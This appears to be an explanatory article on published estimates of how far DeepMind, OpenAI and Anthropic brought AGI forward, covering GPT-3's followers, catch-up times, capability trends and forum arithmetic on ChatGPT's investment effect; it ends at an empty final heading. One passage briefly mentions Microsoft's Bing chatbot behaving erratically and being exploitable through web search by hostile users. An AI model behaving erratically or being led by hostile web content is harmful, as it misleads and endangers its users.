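# Estimates of how much DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic shortened the time to AGI

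## The three labs and what a timeline estimate measures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the leading companies trying to build it. All three had founders who thought AGI could be dangerous and hoped it would go better if careful people were among the first to build it. Critics reply that the companies brought AGI closer, leaving less time to learn how to make it safe. The few published estimates of this speedup range from about a week to seven years, and most come from forum exchanges and interviews rather than formal studies.

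Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of building AGI. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes Hassabis hesitating on a conference stage that August before saying the term aloud. The safety motive is harder to find in the company's own publicity. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, gave the mission as answering the world's biggest questions by recreating intelligence, and offered no safety reason for the founding. Legg, however, ranked AI in 2011 as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. People who think DeepMind sped up the field usually point to DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games in 2013, and to AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016. Hassabis credits the two, along with advances at other labs, with turning a "very unfashionable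 area" into a vibrant one. He was praising his own company's work, and he didn't estimate the effect in years.

OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that the good human-level AI could do society, and the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly", were equally hard to imagine. The founders wanted there to be a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest when such AI came within reach. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) both quoted OpenAI as wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the announcement on OpenAI's site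 no longer includes "safely". Critics fault OpenAI for training GPT-3 and launching ChatGPT, both explained below.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers need large models to study, because some safety problems may only appear in near-human-level systems and some safety methods only work on large models. It also acknowledged that safety-motivated research might itself hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. Critics usually say that competition from Anthropic pushed OpenAI to release products sooner. Members of Anthropic's founding team also led the GPT-3 effort while they were still at OpenAI, so anyone adding up the two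 companies' effects has to avoid counting GPT-3 twice.

### Language models, GPT-3, RLHF and ChatGPT

A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller collection chosen to make it behave in a particular way.

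Scaling means improving such a model by training it with more computation, more data and more parameters. Anthropic traces the idea to the mid-2010s, when some of its future staff noticed that bigger systems were consistently smarter and that the computation used for the largest ones was growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of them developed "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a model improves as its size and data grow. Besides their scientific value, the formulas made it less risky to invest in much larger models, because a developer who trusts them can estimate the improvement before paying for the training.

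GPT-3 was the first big bet of this sort. OpenAI posted the paper on 28 May 2020. The model had over 173 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and its training took roughly 250 times the computation. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls "much scoffing" at the expense of training so large a model for moderate gains in test scores. Gwern is a pseudonymous essayist who believed in scaling early and was looking back after two years, so he had some reason to remember the doubters well. If he is right, the bet was not obvious to everyone in 2020, which matters for estimating how soon another company would have made it.

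RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a way of fine-tuning a language model. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI published an early result on learning from human preferences in 2017, which Altman called a rudimentary path to aligning AI with human values in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). A larger team began applying the method to language models in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019. Paul Christiano, who later ran the team and left OpenAI at the start of 2021, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

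ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, gave the public free access to a language model tuned with RLHF. How much of its success came from RLHF is in dispute. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one critic called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano disagreed, saying that the underlying model had improved a lot in the meantime and that he thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He cited side-by-side comparisons of two OpenAI models, in which the successor, tuned with RLHF, was modestly better than the earlier model, tuned by supervised training. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so erratically that he thought it commercially unviable. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though this is an outsider's guess. The Bing system also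 searched the web, which hostile users could exploit in ways that no comparison of test scores would show. Neither the model comparisons nor the Bing example seems strong enough to settle the dispute.

### What a timeline shift is

A timeline is the time left until AGI, or a forecast of its date. A timeline shift is the difference between the date AGI arrives and the date it would have arrived in a counterfactual, a world without a particular lab, decision or release.

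If AGI arrives in January 2032 but would have arrived in January 2034 without GPT-3, then GPT-3 shortened the timeline by two years. Both dates are guesses until AGI arrives. People will then be able to check the first date, but nobody will ever be able to check the second, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had never trained GPT-3.

A forecaster can estimate the gap correctly even if both dates are wrong. Someone who expects AGI in 2042, or in 2044 without GPT-3, also arrives at a gap of two years. But the gap depends partly on how far away AGI is. If AGI is further away, other companies have more time to make up for whatever is missing, so a forecaster who moves the date of AGI a decade later should probably reduce the gap as well.

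Some of the published figures are also averages over several possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance that a release brought AGI forward by two years and a 90% chance that it made no difference, the expected shift is about ten weeks. Two people can therefore agree that no shift is the most likely outcome and still give estimates that differ several-fold, because one of them gives more weight to the unlikely case.

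Guessing the unobservable date is mostly a matter of judging replaceability, the extent to which others would have done the same work anyway, and how soon. If a rival would have trained something like GPT-3 within six months, removing OpenAI's version would have delayed large language models by six months at most. The delay could have been much longer if no rival would have tried for five years.

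### Releases, capabilities, AGI and preparation time

People who argue about timelines often slide between four quantities.

A release date is when the public can first use a product. A capability date is when some developer first has a system that can do the thing in question, whether or not anyone outside knows. The two can be far apart. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and had begun deploying it by March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Dating progress by releases would therefore place Claude most of a year too late. But a release also affects investors, recruits and competitors, which is why Anthropic held Claude back, and capability dates don't capture those effects.

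Pass-through is the share of a shift in some earlier date, such as a product release, that carries over to the date of AGI. If a company releases a product six months early and pass-through is one tenth, AGI comes less than three weeks sooner. Pass-through may be low because researchers keep working and chips keep improving whether or not a given product is on sale. It could also be high, since an early hit draws in money and talent that would otherwise have come later, and their effects may compound. Nobody has measured it. Authors who convert months of product time directly into months of AGI time assume that pass-through equals one, often without saying so.

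Preparation time is the part of the timeline in which researchers can do useful work on making AGI safe. It can increase even if AGI arrives sooner. Suppose researchers can make little progress until they have large language models to experiment on, and that hurrying brings those models in 2020 rather than 2024 and AGI in 2032 rather than 2034. AGI then arrives two years sooner, but researchers get twelve years to prepare instead of ten.

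How seriously to take this depends on how much safety research needs large models. Some evidence suggests that part of it does. Christiano had expected certain successors to RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other or break a task into parts, to start working on a smaller version of GPT-3. He reports that he underestimated the required model size by about two orders of magnitude. But these methods were designed for language models, so his experience is little evidence about theoretical work, which researchers could have continued without such models. Someone who puts more hope in theory will count nearly every year lost before AGI as a lost year of preparation.

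### Four counterfactuals

An estimate also depends on what its author imagines away, and here too there are four versions in circulation.

The smallest change is for a company to hold back one release while keeping the model, the staff and the next model in training. Christiano thought ChatGPT made its impact because the public badly underrated what language models could already do, and that people would soon have realised this anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released. If he is right, delaying ChatGPT would have gained little time. Altman's retrospective says the world took notice of ChatGPT "and then much more" of GPT-4, which is consistent with Christiano's view, although Altman was not addressing this question.

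A larger change is to drop a whole line of research, such as RLHF or scaling, so that somebody else has to discover it or find a substitute. Christiano thought somebody else would probably have tried RLHF, and that if developers had never adopted it, the most likely reason would be that some cruder technique worked as well. His critic answered that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF by the time ChatGPT came out, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because so many of its people came from OpenAI. He said this was a year and a half after GPT-3, but it was two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, which strengthens his argument. However, labs may have been slow to copy RLHF only because nobody had yet shown that it could make a popular product.

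One can also imagine that a lab was never founded. An estimate then requires an assumption about where its people would have gone instead. MIT Technology Review described Sutskever in 2015 as a deep-learning expert at Google. Without OpenAI, he might have stayed there and pursued similar ideas with more computers and less freedom, or he might have worked on something else. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI. The lab's competitors would also have acted differently with one fewer rival.

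The broadest version of the counterfactual assumes that everyone who worried about AI safety stayed out of AI development. Christiano thought the main argument for harm was that safety-motivated people helped train language models, and he considered it more serious than any argument about RLHF. He had named John Schulman, whose team he believed built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work. The critic objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety. If so, Schulman could have made up for the absence of one team's research, but he would not have been there to do so if safety-minded people as a group had stayed away.

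For the same reason, adding up estimates for single labs can give the wrong total. Suppose that DeepMind and OpenAI could each have made up for the other's absence within a year, but that any company without safety-minded founders would have needed five. Removing either lab would then set the field back one year, while removing both would set it back five years rather than two. So a person can consistently believe that OpenAI alone made little difference to the date of AGI and that safety-minded people together made a large difference.

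## The release record: GPT-3, its followers and later trends

GPT-3 offers the best evidence on replaceability, because several rivals built similar models over the next two years and published enough to date them. Ben Cottier assembled that evidence in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts from around the start of 2023. He wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and compiled a database of their dates, costs and team sizes. He also interviewed or wrote to people who had worked on large language models. He was studying diffusion, the spread of a model, or the knowledge needed to build it, from one developer to others, and timelines were only one of his reasons for doing so.

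Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if its developer had trained it to predict text using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, with all its parameters active at every step. Seven of his nine cases met that definition and two were clearly weaker. The first model he found that was better than GPT-3 was DeepMind's Gopher, which finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. It was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, and the first model as good as GPT-3 whose parameters outside researchers could download, if Meta approved their request.

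The gap between GPT-3 and Gopher depends on which dates are compared. The seven-month figure runs from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put DeepMind 14 months behind in capability. DeepMind then waited a year to publish Gopher, so the two papers are about 19 months apart.

Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner, and he thought both companies waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. One OpenAI staff member described the delay as something the company could do about AGI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count." The same person recalled the strain of holding back a result that a rival might publish first. A company with no safety worries might not have waited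 at all, so a safety motive probably slowed the field slightly here.

### What held the followers back

For most developers the obstacle was money. Rethink Priorities estimated that the computation for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million, and that the total was $49 million including failed runs and preliminary experiments. Two years later, Meta paid about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total. Part of the saving came from newer chips, and the rest came from methods and software that other developers had published in the meantime. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, also tried to copy GPT-3 but never obtained enough chips.

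DeepMind and Google already had the computers, engineers and data to train a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's judgement, they lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that the gains from making language models bigger were so predictable. If that's right, OpenAI helped its two strongest rivals mainly by showing them that a model they could have trained earlier was worth training.

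The effect of GPT-3 is hard to estimate. An outsider can work out roughly when a company could have afforded a training run, but would need to know its internal plans to work out when its managers would have approved one if nobody else had gone first. Cottier says he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's or Google's internal plans.

### The six-month estimate

His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

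Nobody announced a comparable model until May 2021, when the South Korean company Naver presented HyperClova. Others then followed in quick succession. Building such a model takes less than a year; Meta finished its own in 78 days, including 33 days of training. Most of the teams that announced models in 2021 therefore had time to start after reading about GPT-3, and Cottier thinks they probably did.

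Cottier ranked publicity as the most important factor that sped up GPT-3's followers. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper to avoid hype and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. For about six weeks, hardly anyone searched for GPT-3 on Google. Then, in mid-July 2020, people with early access began posting demonstrations on Twitter, and searches rose to between 50 and 100 times their earlier level. The most popular demonstrations showed GPT-3 writing working software. Cottier could not tell whether DeepMind and Google responded to the hype, to the paper, or to something their staff had heard before either.

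The most useful testimony came from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and was the last author of the Gopher paper. He told Cottier that the people who worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, well before the GPT-3 paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". By his account, GPT-3 didn't prompt DeepMind to start this work, but the added push suggests that DeepMind would have reached Gopher's size later without it. Irving didn't say how much later.

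Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, thought somebody else would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale. She said Google had the resources before OpenAI did, but she could not tell whether it would have made such a model a priority, and she declined to guess when another group would have done it. She found GPT-3 impressive as engineering rather than surprising. A third researcher, whom Cottier doesn't name, had trained large language models at an AI safety lab. This researcher thought GPT-3 probably pushed other labs towards scaling about a year earlier than otherwise.

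The true figure may be near the bottom of the interval. OpenAI had published its scaling laws in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and a developer who already had a model the size of GPT-2 could have drawn the same conclusion from them. Cottier thought four months might just have been enough to prepare, train and evaluate a GPT-3. But nobody did so, or published anything similar in the following six months. A rival might have been about to announce a similar model and held it back to make it more novel, but Cottier gave this less than even odds.

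Irving also says that DeepMind's early scaling work had a safety purpose, because its staff wanted large language models for alignment schemes in which people communicate with an AI and break problems into parts. So the rival effort that would have replaced GPT-3 was partly a safety project too, and one of its senior people had just come from OpenAI. Cottier's six-month figure estimates only the effect of GPT-3 on two rivals, with every lab and researcher otherwise in place. It would be a poor guide to what would have happened without OpenAI, and even less useful for estimating what would have happened if everyone worried about AI safety had stayed out of the field.

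Cottier uses the same numbers for a second claim that is hard to reconcile with the first. Rethink Priorities also says that, had OpenAI not published the relevant papers, it would have taken six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18, before anyone else discovered either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities. For the model, this can't be quite right if GPT-3 helped its followers, because DeepMind needed seven months even with that help, and an unaided rival is unlikely to have needed only six. If we take the speedup as the better-supported claim, Gopher would have finished training around June 2021 instead of December 2020. The first GPT-3-like model would have appeared some 13 months after OpenAI's paper, assuming nobody else got there before DeepMind.

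The followers were six months ahead of where they would otherwise have been, and the best published language model was perhaps a year ahead. The six-month figure is the better starting point if AGI eventually comes from one of the followers. The one-year figure is more relevant if AGI comes from OpenAI, although OpenAI would not be in the race in a counterfactual that removes it.

### How early was GPT-3?

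Cottier drew on the interviews for his six-month figure, but he began with a separate estimate of how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than informed people would have expected. That estimate was 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17. (He also gives the interval as dates, but its end date, October 2022, is 29 months after GPT-3's publication and looks like a mistake, so the figures in months are the ones to use.) The 11-month estimate is a weighted average of three numbers.

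| Method | Months early | Weight | Contribution in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computation | 25 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Upper range of the same trend | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One researcher's remark | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 10.9 |

The first method uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computation developers use to train their models. Cottier cut Epoch's chart off just before GPT-3 and extended several trend lines to see when each would reach GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations. Five lines gave delays of 9, 17, 22, 33 and 75 months. He put the most weight on the 17-month line, which follows the roughly sixfold yearly growth in language models' training computation since the start of the deep-learning era. The weighted average delay was 25 months.

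The 75-month result has a weight of only one tenth but accounts for 7.5 months of the 25-month average. Cottier treated it as an outlier when he calculated how widely the five results varied, but kept it in the average. Without it, the average would be about 19 months and the overall estimate about 9 months.

He also names a more basic problem with the first method. A trend line through all models predicts when the average model will reach a given size, but GPT-3 was predictably not an average model. People following the field in early 2020 would have watched the most expensive models, which are usually well above the line. They therefore probably expected a model of GPT-3's size earlier than the first method suggests.

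The second method is meant to correct for this. It was fairly common for a model to use ten times more computation than the trend line, as Google's chatbot Meena did in January 2020. Cottier therefore looked for the date when the line reached a tenth of GPT-3's computation, so that a model of GPT-3's size would be unusual but not bizarre. That date was late July 2020, two months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. He thought this method was closer to what he wanted to know and gave it half the weight, although he chose the factor of ten by looking at the chart rather than by calculating a range.

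The third number is the unnamed researcher's remark that GPT-3 had sped up other labs by about a year. Cottier acknowledges that this remark isn't about when anyone expected GPT-3. It is a direct guess at the speedup, so it belongs with the interviews, where he uses it again as evidence for the six months. He therefore counts it twice, though he notes that it had only a small weight in the first calculation.

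About 70% of the 11 months therefore comes from a method whose author thinks it errs on the late side. Dropping that method and keeping the other two in proportion leaves about five months. Dropping the researcher's remark as well leaves two months. The 11-month figure depends too much on the choice of methods to be quoted by itself. The stated interval of 5 to 17 months also looks too narrow, since a reasonable change of method can move the central estimate to its lower edge or below.

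Even a much better extrapolation would only measure how surprising GPT-3 was. A rival could have been close to finishing a similar model in secret, in which case GPT-3 would have surprised outsiders without changing much. Or the trend might have predicted a model of that size in 2021, but no company would have been willing to pay for it then. Cottier thought GPT-3 was surprising because OpenAI was willing to spend the money and solve the engineering problems, and extrapolating a trend cannot show who else would have been willing to do so.

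He then used his judgement to lower the estimate from 11 months to six. His reasons were that Turc had not been very surprised and that the leading labs had taken a growing interest in language models since 2018, when OpenAI published the first GPT and Google published BERT. He widened the interval because he knew very little about the rivals' plans. The six-month estimate is more credible than the calculation behind it, because leaving out the weakest method gives a similar figure of five months. But two of the three pieces of evidence for it are impressions, and the wide interval is more informative than the midpoint.

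The six-month estimate is also for a shift in language-model scaling around 2020–21. Cottier doesn't convert it into a shift in when AGI arrives, which would require guessing how much of the earlier shift would last. For example, if computing power was going to limit everyone a few years later, DeepMind and Google might have reached the same point by 2025 with or without their early start.

### Catch-up times since GPT-4

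Later models provide more cases, though nobody has studied them in the same depth. Catch-up time is the time between one developer's model and the first comparable model from another. Two benchmark series can be used to track it over several years. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a single benchmark of machine-learning tasks. Both compare closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, with open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

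| Leading model | Follower | Catch-up time | Source and qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months | Rethink Priorities; to the end of training |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | Rethink Priorities; first open equal |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 12 months | Epoch AI; index scores of 127 and 126 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | 14 months | Epoch AI; open, within the margin of error |
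| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4 months | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*; open, not fully level |

After GPT-3, o1 is the most interesting case because it also introduced a new approach. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored above the o1 preview and slightly below the full o1 on Epoch AI's index. By these measures, OpenAI kept its lead from a major advance for less than half a year.

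The average gap between open and closed models has been short too. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). The lag varied considerably, and shortly before the first reasoning models came out, Meta's largest open model matched the best closed one. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months since the start of 2026.

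Their method is generous to the followers because it counts a small deficit as having caught up. For each day in the period, they took the best open model and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag becomes six months. Epoch AI says even this may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't practise on, and because the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. On one of Epoch AI's specialised tests, which involves reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, its *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months.

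Without OpenAI, the delay could have been several times the catch-up time of about four months, because the followers learned from the leader. They knew that such a model could be built and roughly how much computation it took. For GPT-3 they also had a paper describing the model's design and training settings, and EleutherAI copied many of those settings because it lacked the resources to search for its own. Meta built on training code that Nvidia had first written for its own language model, whose design was heavily based on GPT-2. More recently, developers have also been able to train their models on the answers of a leading one, a technique called distillation.

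Catch-up times can also overstate how much OpenAI sped up progress. Much of the data is about open models, whose developers often have less computing power than the leading companies and would not have been first without OpenAI. If Google would have built something like GPT-4 by the end of 2023, the fact that DeepSeek took until May 2024 hardly matters to the estimate. Rivals may also be slower to build something that already exists, since coming second earns less attention. Cottier found that nine of the first ten GPT-3-like models from other developers were attempts to improve on GPT-3 or differ from it, and only Meta's was meant as a copy.

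So a short catch-up time is consistent with two explanations. DeepSeek and Anthropic may already have been working on reasoning models in the summer of 2024 and would have released them at about the same time without o1, or they may have changed course after seeing o1 and moved very quickly. Irving's remarks place DeepMind between these two cases for GPT-3, but the published figures on o1 include no similar evidence about DeepSeek or Anthropic.

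### Do the trends bend?

If the labs sped up the field a great deal, one might expect visibly faster progress after GPT-3, ChatGPT or o1. For GPT-3, training computation is the easiest measure to check, because Cottier's calculation already includes the earlier trend. Had language models continued at that rate, a developer at the upper edge of the trend would have matched GPT-3's computation in July 2020 and GPT-4's around November 2022, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The same developer would have matched Grok 4's computation in the summer of 2024, about a year before xAI released that model. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and a few record models are a crude substitute for a fitted trend. Still, they give no sign that training computation grew faster after GPT-3 or ChatGPT than before, and if anything it grew slightly more slowly.

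This is some evidence against a large effect, but it is weaker than it looks, because the old pace became harder to sustain as training runs grew more expensive. A team leader can approve a sixfold increase in a $10,000 budget, but the same increase in a $50 million budget needs a board's approval. Growth might have slowed sharply around 2020 if nobody had shown that the money would be well spent. If the labs prevented that slowdown, a chart would show a nearly straight line even though they had brought AGI years closer.

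The labs also built many of the models used to fit the trend line. OpenAI trained GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the top position on Epoch's index in mid-2024. The trend therefore describes progress with the labs present, and extending it past a release can't show what would have happened without them. That would require a comparable series of models from developers who had neither learned from these labs nor competed with them, and there were probably no such developers after 2020.

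Epoch's capabilities index shows progress speeding up in 2024, but its usable history is too short to measure GPT-3's effect. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026), 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin said the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He cautioned that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. For example, Epoch AI's own analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts the change in April 2024 and the later rate at about 90% above the earlier one.

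A second series changes pace around the same time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that the best models can complete half the time. Wiblin reports that this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months afterwards. The two series overlap in what they test, so they are not fully independent, but together they make it fairly likely that something changed in 2024.

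The best score on Epoch AI's index did not start rising faster soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It rose by only about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 20 in the next 14 months. Any effect of ChatGPT must therefore have been delayed. This is plausible if ChatGPT sped up progress by increasing investment, because chips and data centres take a year or two to order and build. But with a delay that long, almost any acceleration in 2024 or 2025 could be attributed to ChatGPT, and the index can't be used to test that claim.

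The case for o1 is stronger, but the statistical break in April 2024 came five months before the preview was released. The date of the break may be imprecise, since there were so few leading models to fit. Or progress may have already picked up for other reasons, and reasoning models continued it. Wiblin also points to a broader method behind these models' gains in programming, which is to train them on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. Several companies now use this method heavily, and OpenAI's head start with it explains only part of the gains.

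Even if o1 caused the whole acceleration, and it would have begun later without OpenAI, later capabilities would have been delayed by less than OpenAI's head start, because progress would have continued at the slower rate in the meantime. If the fast rate is r times the slow rate and the acceleration comes D months late, every later level of capability arrives D × (1 − 1/r) months late. With Epoch's 90% increase, r is 1.9, so a four-month delay in reasoning models would delay later capabilities by just under two months. With Wiblin's figure of two to three times, the delay would be between two months and a little under three.

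On the same assumptions, a two-year delay would mean a loss of 11 to 16 months. The result depends far more on whether the delay is four months or two years than on which of the two estimates of the acceleration is used. The length of the delay depends on what DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic would have done if they had never seen OpenAI's o1.

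## Arithmetic from investment: the release of ChatGPT

If ChatGPT brought AGI closer, it probably did so by drawing money and competitors into the field, and catch-up times are a poor measure of that. The most detailed attempt to quantify this effect is a string of forum comments from early 2023. On 25 January, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on LessWrong, a forum with a lot of discussion of AI safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and whose critical views on RLHF and the Bing chatbot came up earlier, objected in the comments. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka thought the release had shortened timelines by closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

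Neither man was neutral. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and was defending that work. Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF would make language models easier to sell, and ChatGPT's success seemed to prove him right. Both estimates were also quick guesses, and Christiano said he hadn't thought much about his.

### How Habryka got to $10 billion

Habryka thought ChatGPT should count as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano called this unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT had raised even OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, and he attributed much of that valuation to GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and the programming model Codex. Habryka replied that he meant investment across the whole industry, and that most of the increase was probably money Google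 would redirect internally and new investment in other AI companies.

Christiano also suspected that Habryka gave the release of ChatGPT too much credit. Investment in AI also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, the original GPT-3 release and many other factors. If each gets as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total far exceeds the amount by which investment could have varied. So Christiano asked Habryka how much money was going into AI in 2023 and how much that total could plausibly have varied.

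Habryka guessed a total of $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and $100–400 billion being spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total varied by about 50% between years, and that half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. A $10 billion contribution from ChatGPT would be 8–20% of that amount, which he found plausible for the most successful AI product so far. Even 40% wouldn't have seemed crazy to him.

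These steps only check whether the $10 billion is plausible, and every input is a guess. Another commenter thought the total was inflated. He calculated that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, each could hire about 55,000 people at $900,000 per person, including equipment. Their entire workforces were only 100,000 to 200,000. He guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups would make the total $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7%. But a smaller total also leaves less variation to attribute to ChatGPT, which makes the $10 billion harder to defend.

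Christiano then pointed out an accounting mistake that had counted against Habryka. The shares of variance explained by independent causes must add up to 100%, but the sizes of their effects need not. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion. For an effect of $10 billion, ChatGPT therefore needs to explain only 0.6–4% of the product-driven variance. That makes $10 billion easier to believe, but also makes the test much weaker, because an effect of $25 billion would need only 4–25% and might pass too.

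Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting AI investment, he was "probably happy to agree" that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. That figure is $10 billion divided by Habryka's range for total AI investment.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment would bring AGI forward by 1–2 weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He named several factors that would affect the answer, such as how fast investment was already growing, but didn't show a calculation. A simple formula, which neither man used, illustrates why a few per cent more investment might bring AGI forward by a few weeks.

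Suppose that spending alone drives progress and grows at a continuous rate g per year, and that ChatGPT raised it by a lasting fraction f. The field then reaches every later level of spending, and so AGI, sooner by

ln(1 + f) / g years.

If spending triples every year, g is about 1.1, and spending grows by 2% in about a week. A company that is permanently 2% ahead is therefore about a week ahead. An increase of 5% corresponds to 2.3 weeks. The range of 1 to 2.3 weeks is close to Christiano's.

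But the match depends on the growth rate. Tripling each year may be reasonable for spending on the largest training runs, but it is far too fast for Habryka's broad total. At that rate, even the low end of the total would have passed $5 trillion within three years. If spending grows by 50% a year instead, a 2–5% increase equals 2.5 to 6.3 weeks of growth. The same increase saves more time when growth is slower, because the field would have taken longer to reach that level without it.

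Progress that doesn't depend on spending, by contrast, makes the shift smaller. Some researchers would find better training methods, and chips would keep improving, even if AI companies' budgets stayed flat. If this progress is equivalent to spending growth at rate h, the shift becomes ln(1 + f) / (g + h). When h equals g, the shift is half as large.

| Lasting rise in spending | Spending triples yearly | Triples yearly, with equal progress from other causes | Grows 50% yearly |
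|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 weeks | 0.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 5% | 2.3 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| 6% | 2.8 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| 25% | 10.5 weeks | 5.3 weeks | 28.6 weeks |

It is unclear how much progress is independent of spending, because companies also pay for the researchers and experiments that produce better methods. Christiano's estimate of 1–2 weeks is therefore defensible, but so is a figure two or three times as large.

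A temporary increase in spending shortens the time to AGI by much less. Suppose spending was 5% higher throughout 2023 and then returned to its old path. The field would have gained the equivalent of 18 days of work at the 2023 pace. If progress depends on accumulated spending, AGI arrives earlier by the time that work would take at the pace of spending when AGI arrives. That is about two and a half days if spending has grown 50% a year for five years, and less than two hours if it has tripled every year.

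This probably exaggerates how fast a temporary boost fades, because people who join the field in a boom year tend to stay, and their work may attract more money. But it means that how long the increase lasts matters at least as much as its size, particularly for someone who expects AGI to be far off. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano put the chance at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

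He also thought the increase would fade, because without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then spent faster once they realised their mistake. He expected this faster spending, together with the loss of useful safety work on more capable systems, to cancel most of the benefit of the delay. One commenter replied that it would be better still if everyone then chose not to rush. That would preserve the delay, but investors would have to learn that AI is more valuable than they thought and not act on it.

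### Why Habryka's figure was higher

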